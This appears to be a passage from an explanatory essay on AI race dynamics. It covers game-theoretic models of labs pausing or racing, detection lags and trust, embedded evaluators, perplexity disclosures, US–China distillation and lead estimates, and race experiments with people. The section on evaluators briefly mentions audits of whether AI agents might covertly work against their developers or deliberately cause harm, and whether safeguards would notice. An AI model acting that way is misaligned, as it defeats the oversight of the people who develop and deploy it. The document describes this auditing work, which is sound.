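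The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If the most advanced system built so far stayed dangerous forever, stopping would only prevent the hazard from rising further. Firms would then compare their profit growth with λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the example above, this ratio never reaches 0.4, while profit grows at 0.8, so two firms that are level would never stop. A high but constant hazard wouldn't stop them either. *Racing to Ruin* calls this a "nothing left to lose" effect, in which firms that already expect a disaster have little future profit to protect.

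### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The news is reliable, but until it arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

The paper's numerical example has a constant hazard λ of 1, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1. These payoffs, in multiples of a firm's current profit, show that both firms would much prefer to stop together.

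| Course | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| One stops and its rival never finds out | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first gets something between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon the news arrives. While it waits, its rival takes some of its profit and the danger continues. If the average detection lag is too long, stopping first pays less than racing, and racing forever becomes a Nash equilibrium. This happens when the lag is longer than

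(λ − α + β)/(*r*α)

which is 15 units of time here. That is a surprisingly long lag, since at this hazard a race lasts only one unit on average before disaster. With a lag of 15, the rival hears about the stop before a disaster only about 6 percent of the time. But stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing together, so even that small chance is enough to justify stopping first. At a hazard only just above 0.5, the limit falls to about 5.

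Impatience and faster profit growth also shorten the lag that firms can tolerate. Even when the lag is too long, racing forever is only one possible outcome, and it is also possible that both firms stop.

If a firm learns sooner that its rival has stopped, it would rather stop first than race forever, but it would prefer to stop second. The last column below shows a firm's payoff if its rival has just stopped and the firm keeps racing until it finds out.

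| Average detection lag | Stops first | Rival has just stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 0.5 | 6.27 | 8.08 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

The firm that stops second keeps whatever lead it built during the lag. So once the hazard reaches the level where both ought to stop, each has a reason to hold out and hope the other stops first. Economists call this a *war of attrition*. The frontier advances further than it would have under perfect monitoring.

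Faster detection shortens the overshoot because a firm gains less by outlasting its rival. With these numbers and a short lag, outlasting the rival is worth about 7.5 times the lag multiplied by current profit. Two firms that both hold out for one more lag lose about the same amount, so holding out for long makes no sense. When detection is already fast, halving the lag roughly halves the paper's upper limit on the expected overshoot.

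### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that if it stops and its rival learns of this, the rival will stop too. *Racing to Ruin* next supposes that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Such a rival needn't be crazy, because a firm that believed the hazard was below α would also keep racing. Estimates of the danger differ enough to make such a firm quite likely.

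Stopping beside a rival that never will stop costs 0.44 compared with racing, the difference between 1.18 and 0.74. A firm has to weigh this cost against the benefit if its rival is rational. The benefit depends on how they stop:

- If rational firms have a common date for stopping, a firm could cheat by racing on until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. With an average lag of 2, cheating gives it 5.45 instead of 10, so keeping to the date is worth 4.55. It will do so if the odds that its rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55, or a trust of about 9 percent.
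- If there is no such date, a firm has to stop first and wait for its rival to notice. That gives it 3.24 instead of 1.18, a benefit of 2.06, and requires a trust of about 17 percent.

When trust is below 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria for rational firms. Above 17 percent, a firm would stop first if its rival seemed too likely to hold out, so two rational firms rarely race forever. At 50 percent trust, the chance that they do is at most about 4 percent.

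These thresholds are low because they assume an extreme hazard of 1. At a hazard of 0.6, the same formulas imply that every equilibrium is a race unless trust is above about 38 percent. Labs need more trust to avoid a race when the technology is less dangerous, because racing against a reckless rival is then less of a disaster.

One would expect better monitoring to help, and eventually it does. But with trust at about 8 percent, this is what happens as the average lag gets shorter:

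| Average detection lag | Can rational firms stop? |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | yes, together on a common date |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | no, they always race |
| Less than 0.56 | yes, one first and the other after it |

If news that a rival has stopped travels slowly, a firm that waits for confirmation will race for a long time after the rival has stopped, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. With faster news, waiting adds little extra racing, so each firm waits for the other to stop and neither does. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still, because a rational rival will then follow almost immediately. Even with instant news, a trust level of 8 percent guarantees only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 30 percent.

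Hassabis's answer at the forum is compatible with either of the last two rows. A lab that will pause when it knows that the others have paused waits for confirmation, so some lab still has to pause first.

### How long a lab can race in secret

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm cannot see that its rival has stopped, but in the resumable race it is more worrying that a firm cannot see that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed deployment lag, *L*, between a firm developing a capability and releasing it. Until release, the capability earns no profit, creates no danger, and is invisible to the rival.

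Two firms are pacing when one secretly starts to race. Its rival sees nothing unusual for a time *L*, and by then the cheat has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* that it will never lose, since both firms race at the same speed from then on. With a constant hazard, the cheat's payoff is

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. The first term is its profit before the rival reacts, and the second is its profit afterwards. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), so the longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing, *L\**, is the one that makes the two payoffs equal.

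In the last section's example (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.75), cheating was worth more than pacing if the rival never reacted, and less if the rival reacted at once. The formula gives an *L\** of about 0.27 model time units, which don't correspond to months or any other calendar unit. At that lag, the cheat's lead raises its profit by about 14 percent compared with a race in which the firms stay level. The table shows how quickly the limit changes with the hazard.

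| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

Secrecy therefore matters only between the two cutoffs. Below the first, firms won't pace even when they can see everything, and above the second, they can pace without threats. Joint racing also remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so transparency allows firms to pace but doesn't guarantee that they will.

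The assumption that a model is harmless until release is doubtful, since a company's own staff and systems use it first. If hidden models were dangerous from the start, a firm that raced in secret would run the risk before earning anything from the model, so cheating would be less tempting. But its rival would face a danger it could not see.

### Why more information can raise or lower the risk

These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, in which teams that knew about capabilities often took more risks than teams that knew nothing. According to Fudenberg and Koh, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) is about how incomplete information on unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

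The two sets of results concern different information about rivals. In a one-shot race, a team learns how strong its rivals are, but no team can respond to another's choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, the important information is whether a rival has stopped or sped up, and a firm can still respond to it.

A lab's disclosures usually reveal both its position and its speed, because publishing its latest capability shows rivals how close the race is, and publishing regularly shows how fast the lab is moving. Close competitors that want to coordinate their pace would do best to share their speed but not their exact position. An outside inspector could in principle certify that a lab had advanced no faster than agreed without revealing how far it had got. A lab with a large lead has less to fear from full disclosure, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader that knows it is far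 ahead takes more precautions.

### What outsiders can see

By the time a company releases a model to the public, it may already be using a better one. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an evaluation organisation, test internal models and see the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. The companies also showed METR non-public evidence about how they control their AI agents. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models.

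This was a real advance in openness, but it would have done little to help rivals in a pacing agreement tell whether one of the four companies had secretly sped up. METR was investigating whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies, not how fast the companies were developing. Its report appeared on 19 May, about seven weeks after the February and March period it covered, so anything rivals did learn would have come late. METR also gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which of their non-public evidence METR published.

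Rivals could instead watch computing power, since data centres are hard to hide. But a data centre's size doesn't show how it is being used. In Gan's model, the danger depends on how each lab divides its computing power, so an observer who knew only the total couldn't tell a pacing lab from a racing one. Labs also learn to get more from the same hardware. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks these efficiency gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration. If so, counting chips would miss that part.

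Somebody has to be inside a lab to see how it uses its computers. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an *embedded evaluator*, an independent assessor who works within a company and follows its internal research, could shorten or remove the lag. They also suggest that firms might benefit from committing to having one.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

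| Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training |

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo's arrangement shows why. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo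 can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

These terms are sensible for a safety audit, but they are a weak way of telling rivals that OpenAI has sped up, because none of the four assignments is to measure its speed. METR and Goodfire will be close enough to large training runs to notice a good deal, but rivals have to wait for the published report, and the timing of their discovery is what matters in the equilibrium models. Four months of access is also too short to support an agreement meant to last for years.

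The agreements could affect trust as well as detection. A lab that intended never to stop would have little reason to let outsiders watch its training runs, so letting them in is some evidence of good faith. Promising employee-level access and then granting less is evidence against it. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed with other AI companies.

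By early December, Amodei wanted the law to require AI companies to admit evaluators, rather than leaving the decision to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks any effective AI law should contain five elements, including embedded evaluators with employee-like access. A law would help most with the problem of who goes first, because every lab would admit evaluators at the same time.

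### Publishing a measure of progress

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the *perplexity* of the company's base models, which rivals could not have learned from its products. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the figures from GPT-3.5 onwards. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. A model that has narrowed the next piece of text to ten equally likely options has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

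OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The last two rows of the table come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | useful step-by-step reasoning |
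| Below 0.8 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | further major abilities, not yet seen |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and to cross them only when they have better ways of understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity is attractive for a pacing agreement because a lab can measure it on a base model long before customers see any product built on that model. The published graph includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, which was then OpenAI's latest release. If labs published such figures as soon as they had them, the detection lag for this part of their work could be much shorter than the deployment lag.

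But training the base model is only part of a lab's work. Mowshowitz points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through later stages of training and by teaching models to reason at length, neither of which lowers a base model's perplexity. A lab could have kept to a strict perplexity limit throughout and still have raced. Any agreement would need a second measure to cover progress made after the base model is finished.

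Comparing labs is also difficult. Models divide text into pieces in different ways, and a model that predicts longer pieces has a harder task at each step. Microsoft tested one of its base models on OpenAI's sample, and Head Topics (2026, in Japanese) reports a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the head of Microsoft's AI division says different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If labs shared a test sample, one could train on it and get an inflated score, or avoid similar data and appear further behind than it was. An embedded evaluator could hold the sample and run the test, so the two kinds of disclosure would be more useful together than apart.

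OpenAI accepts that its figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". That could make a close race more dangerous if the competitors can't agree to slow down. A lab's present speed is much harder to judge from one set of past figures than from a regular series. As of late November, Hindustan Times had found no comparable details from other labs (*OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*), and Pachocki had not proposed a first limit or a date.

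Even a regular series of perplexity figures would be better at exposing a lab that had sped up than at confirming that one had slowed down. A sudden drop in perplexity is hard to explain any other way. If the figure stays flat, the lab may have capped its capability, or it may have moved its computers to a kind of training that perplexity doesn't measure. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms wait for proof that a rival has stopped and always get it eventually, but real labs may never get it.

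## When followers depend on the leader's progress

A leader has less need to check whether its rivals have slowed down if their progress depends on its own. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese AI companies to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have to slow down too.

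In the models described so far, followers don't need the leader's progress to keep advancing. A firm may choose to slow down when its rival does, but it can always continue at full speed. Amodei made the same assumption about China in September 2026. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that aren't pacing will pull ahead.

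### What a follower can copy

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers often distill their own models into smaller versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Anthropic had reported three Chinese firms for using over 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months.

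A lab at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so it relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. American firms now use more than half of their computing power for this and related techniques. A follower can skip much of the trial and error by training on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

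A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, uses the broader term *drafting*, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling, Chinese labs can adopt efficiency gains that US labs have already proven, buy the same training data months later for much less, read about promising techniques, or steal secrets and even whole models. Researchers who change jobs also take ideas with them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But US labs can also copy Chinese labs, especially when those labs publish their models.

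### How far behind would China be on its own?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are about 6 to 7 months behind US labs, and that they would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US work. The first figure comes from comparing test scores. The second builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

1. The top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad.
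2. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months, judging by limited evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments.

ChinaTalk's author suspects that drafting as a whole is worth slightly more than 6.5 months, because it includes more than distillation.

The 13 to 14 months is an inference, because nobody can observe a Chinese AI industry that has no American one to follow. Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, thinks distillation might help as much as having several times more computing power, though probably not ten times. That fits IFP's estimate, which 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* translates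 into four times as many chips. But Epoch AI and IFP both draw on DeepSeek's experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. In those experiments, the saving was several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test.

Some people who work on these models doubt that distillation matters much. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that it mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the big improvements. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the three campaigns that Anthropic reported "very mixed". Moonshot, one of the accused firms, attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If the sceptics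 are right, Chinese labs have kept close mainly by their own efforts, and an American slowdown wouldn't hold them back much.

In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. One company's experience is only a rough test, but it suggests that distillation had some value.

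### A six-month slowdown

Suppose US labs work at half speed for a year, which leaves them six months behind where they would have been. The calculations below assume an initial US lead of 6.5 months and measure all progress in months at the normal US pace.

An independent follower loses nothing, so the lead shrinks to 0.5 months. A completely dependent follower always stays 6.5 months behind, so the lead doesn't change. IFP's numbers suggest a follower between these extremes, which would be 13 months behind on its own and closes half of that gap by copying. If the leader loses *S* months, its lead becomes

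(13 − *S*)/2

A six-month slowdown therefore costs the leader three months of its lead.

| Follower | Lead now | After losing 6 months | After losing 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| Closes half the gap by copying | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Completely dependent | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A partly dependent follower overtakes the leader only after a slowdown of more than 13 months, twice what Amodei's reasoning would allow. The follower's dependence also affects safety if the danger depends on the frontier. A 12-month slowdown sets the frontier back 12 months if the follower is partly dependent, but only 6.5 months if it is independent, because an independent follower has overtaken the leader by then.

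The 6.5 and 13 months are estimates, and the calculation assumes that the follower's own work continues at the old pace and that copying always closes half of the remaining gap. If copying is instead worth a fixed 6.5 months, the lead shrinks as fast as it does against an independent follower, but the follower can only draw level, not overtake, until the leader has lost 13 months. Both versions are too optimistic if a follower that has caught up can build on what it copied. Epoch AI thinks that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the frontier later.

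### Restricting what labs can use

ChinaTalk's analysis considers two ways of slowing AI. In the first, the United States restricts what labs can use, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. The analysis concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

One reason is that computing power has diminishing returns. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a lab that gives up a large share loses much less ground than the size of the cut suggests. If a 16-fold advantage (four doublings) gives a 13-month lead and every doubling contributes equally, each one adds 3.25 months. The table applies this rate to cuts in US computing power, before accounting for any copying by the follower.

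| Share given up | Remaining advantage | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.7 times | 0.1 |
| 25% | 12 times | 1.3 |
| 50% | 8 times | 3.3 |
| 75% | 4 times | 6.5 |

If Chinese labs still close half the gap by copying, these losses are also halved, so US labs could give up half of their computing power and lose only about 1.6 months of their 6.5-month lead. Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, which is at most about three days of progress on the same scale.

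A fixed ceiling would set the United States back more than a one-time cut. If US computing power stayed constant, the United States would lose another 3.25 months every time China doubled its own. The scale also does not measure the effect of a ban on automating AI research, which could cause a much larger loss if automation becomes the main source of progress.

The United States can also protect its lead by reducing China's computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models. On the scale above, losing all of these clusters would put Chinese labs about two months further behind. The six months in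 the title appear to measure a lead in computing power, which is worth less than the same lead in capability. The article also describes enforcement as doubtful.

### Delaying releases

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, labs develop at the usual speed but hold new models back for longer to test them. This delay can slow followers too, although it doesn't cap development. If US labs waited six more months to release models, the newest models available to copy would be six months further behind the frontier.

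The next table repeats the earlier calculation for a six-month delay, assuming for simplicity that labs now release models as soon as they are ready and that followers copy only what is public.

| Follower | Lead of the best US model | Lead of the best released US model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Closes half the gap by copying | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Completely dependent | 12.5 | 6.5 |

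If the leader delays its releases, its true lead stays the same or grows, while the lead that customers see shrinks by as much as it would in a six-month slowdown. ChinaTalk also expects delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it. Theft and gossip would reduce the effect because they can pass the leader's progress to followers before a release.

But the same delays could make it harder for US labs to coordinate their pace, because a longer deployment lag makes close rivals more tempted to race in secret unless they can see each other's unreleased work.

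### Why estimates of the lag differ

The larger a leader's lead, the longer it can slow down without being overtaken, and published estimates of the US lead range from almost nothing to more than a year. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites both Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the lead, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who estimates it at six to nine months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months.

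Part of the disagreement is about which models to compare. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. It finds an average lag of four months between *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the four-month average covers only the period since January 2026. That average also depends on what counts as catching up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) counts a statistical tie, and the lag would be six months if the open model had to match the closed model's score.

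The measured gap also depends on the choice of tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed on cybersecurity tests like closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. Because the two organisations used different tests, the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

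Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* reports that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Measuring the lead from public release dates may also understate it, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's estimate would add about two months to the lead.

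Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A leader considering slowing down needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that this second gap is harder to estimate because it depends on future computing power, talent and the help that AI gives to research. The two gaps can differ greatly if the leader has recently jumped ahead. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, notes that the best closed model was already much stronger, scoring 60 against GLM-5.2's 51.

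### Rivals that can manage without the leader

These calculations concern a joint slowdown by American labs. If Anthropic alone adopted a cap, Chinese labs could learn from OpenAI and Google instead. The cap also wouldn't do much to slow OpenAI and Google, which have enormous computing power and do their own frontier research. Google kept releasing models during a delay by Anthropic. Followers' dependence on the leader is therefore a much better argument for a national cap than for a cap by one company.

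Chinese labs may also become less dependent on the leader. ChinaTalk's analysis finds that they seem to have relied most on the leader's progress in software engineering, where they are also closest to the frontier. AI research consists largely of software work, so followers may be copying the skill they need to advance alone. However, Epoch AI expects automated research to favour labs with more computing power, because they can run more copies of the best systems. A US cap that banned automated research would give up that advantage, while Chinese labs could automate as much as their computing power allowed.

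American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If nobody could copy, the US lead in the example would eventually grow to 13 months, and a six-month slowdown would leave a lead of 7 months instead of 3.5. Chinese labs would no longer slow down with the leader, but they would start from much further back. The risk is that they would then invest in becoming independent, as ByteDance has. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* argues that imitation has helped China catch up quickly but may make it harder to overtake.

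A cap also reduces the revenue a lab needs to pay for computing power and staff. Measures against distillation alone might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt US labs but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese ones. If only one US lab slowed down, much of its lost revenue would probably go to its American rivals, and researchers who wanted to build the most capable systems might move there too.

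Because computing power is scarce, rivals could buy any chips a lab gave up. If two labs are level and one gives up half its computing power, it falls 3.3 months behind on IFP's scale when nobody else uses those chips, but 5.2 months behind when the other lab buys them. It can avoid the larger loss by keeping the chips and using them to serve customers or do safety research. ByteDance can offer inferior models for a while because it has other income, but a company that sells only AI cannot do so for nearly as long.

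## How people and language models play race games

Labs that copy each other's technology may also copy a successful lab's carelessness, even if nobody has worked out that this is the best response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race based on this idea. Later studies had people and language models play versions of that race.

### A race in rounds

The race is *W* steps long, and in each round a player develops either safely or unsafely. A safe player advances one step and pays for precautions, while an unsafe player skips that payment and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The players share a small income each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

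An unsafe player may suffer a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. The chance of disaster is *p* if the player is unsafe in every round and *p*/2 if it is unsafe in half of them. A regulator may also catch an unsafe player in any round, and the player then loses that round's income.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies in a race where safe play slows development and so resembles a cap. A player that is always safe keeps a unilateral cap, and one that is always unsafe races. A *conditionally safe* player keeps a conditional cap by starting safe and then copying its rival's last move.

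In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round, so payoffs can be roughly measured as shares of the prize earned per *W* rounds. If *s* is 1.5, unsafe players finish in two-thirds of the time safe players take, so they earn their winnings faster.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 1.5(1 − *p*) | 0.75(1 − *p*) |

### When players copy whoever earns more

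*Evolutionary game theory* studies populations in which successful strategies spread. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with another's and may switch. In Han and colleagues' race, a player earning *f*_A copies one earning *f*_B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(*f*_B − *f*_A)))

where β measures how strongly players react to a difference. At β = 0.1, a player copies someone who earns the same amount half of the time, and someone who earns 10 more 73 percent of the time. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

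Suppose *p* is 0.6 and everyone is safe, so each player gets 0.5. One player tries unsafe development and gets 0.6, and others copy that player. As unsafe play spreads, unsafe players increasingly meet each other and get only 0.3. But a safe player who meets an unsafe one gets nothing, so switching back would leave a player worse off. Safe play dies out, and everyone ends up with 0.3 instead of 0.5.

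| Risk of disaster (*p*) | Better for all players | What copying leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | unsafe | unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe |
| Above 78% | safe | safe |

The two boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). The middle zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 percent. At higher risks it is a stag hunt, but copying still leads to unsafe play because unsafe play is risk-dominant. With five teams instead of two, the upper boundary rises to 94 percent because a single unsafe team can take the prize from the other four.

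A conditional cap doesn't help in a short race. An unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round, and a player that copies it from then on never closes the gap. The regulator also makes little difference, because a round's lost income is small compared with the prize.

In a very long race, income matters more than the distant prize, and conditional caps do much better. In Han and colleagues' example without a regulator, copying favours conditionally safe players over racers when the risk is above 25 percent, but favours always-safe players over racers only when it is above 64 percent. Players earn more from everyone being safe only if the risk is above 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that when players are safer than is good for their earnings, policy should encourage them to take risks. But they measure welfare by the players' average payoff, which leaves out any harm to the public.

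Copying probably favours unsafe play even more among real labs. The players in this race compare average payoffs, which include the chance of disaster, but real labs can see only how their rivals have done so far. A lab that takes a large risk looks successful until the disaster happens.

### Unequal players and sanctions

Everyone in that population can meet everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places players on networks, where they race against and copy only their neighbours. On a square grid, where every player has four neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks with a few highly connected players, called *hubs*, unsafe play became much less common in short races, though the dilemma didn't disappear.

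The difference seems to come from the hubs' earnings. A hub takes part in many races, so its total payoff can be high, and its neighbours tend to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as on the grid.

They also made some players permanently safe, whatever the others did. In short races, making the hubs safe led many other players to become safe too. In very long races, one permanently safe player in the largest hub was usually enough to make a whole population of 1,000 safe.

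This is the most encouraging result for a unilateral cap in these models, but it may not apply to the leading AI labs. The few leading labs mostly compete directly with each other, so they resemble the original population more than a network with hubs. Also, a hub earns a lot mainly because it takes part in many races, so a rival that understood this could copy the hub's business without being cautious.

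Sanctions can also stop safe play from dying out, but they don't always raise the players' earnings. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found that punishing unsafe players can slow them down but also hold back innovation where the risk is low. Rewards for safe players don't have this drawback. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that sanctioning unsafe play unconditionally lowers welfare in some short races. If the risk in the example above is below 33 percent, all the players earn more by being unsafe, so a sanction that makes them play safe lowers their earnings. Whether that counts as over-regulation depends on how much a disaster would harm everyone else.

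### A version for human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Han and Elias Fernández Domingos tested a version of the race on people. In every round, two players each choose Safe, which moves them one step, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. The payoffs for matching choices are the ones given earlier: each player gets 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If only one chooses Unsafe, that player gets 2.4 points and the other gets 0.6.

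The game lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average game lasts nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. Only a player who wins or ties can then lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk, *p*, times the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe.

If neither player ever changes its choice, the expected payoffs are easy to calculate.

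| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Prize | Nine rounds | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 50 | 9 × 1 | 59 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 9 × 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 100 | 9 × 2.4 | 121.6(1 − *p*) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 50 | 9 × 2 | 68(1 − *p*) |

Safe play is a best response to a safe rival when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), so the maximum risk *p* must be at least 0.515. Unsafe play is a best response to an unsafe rival when 68(1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, so *p* must be at most 0.921. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to be unsafe when *p* is below 0.515, and for both to be safe when it is above 0.921. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria.

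The experiment used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. The last column below shows the probability a player must assign to the rival playing safe before safe play has the higher expected payoff.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Trust needed to play safe |
|---|---|---|---|
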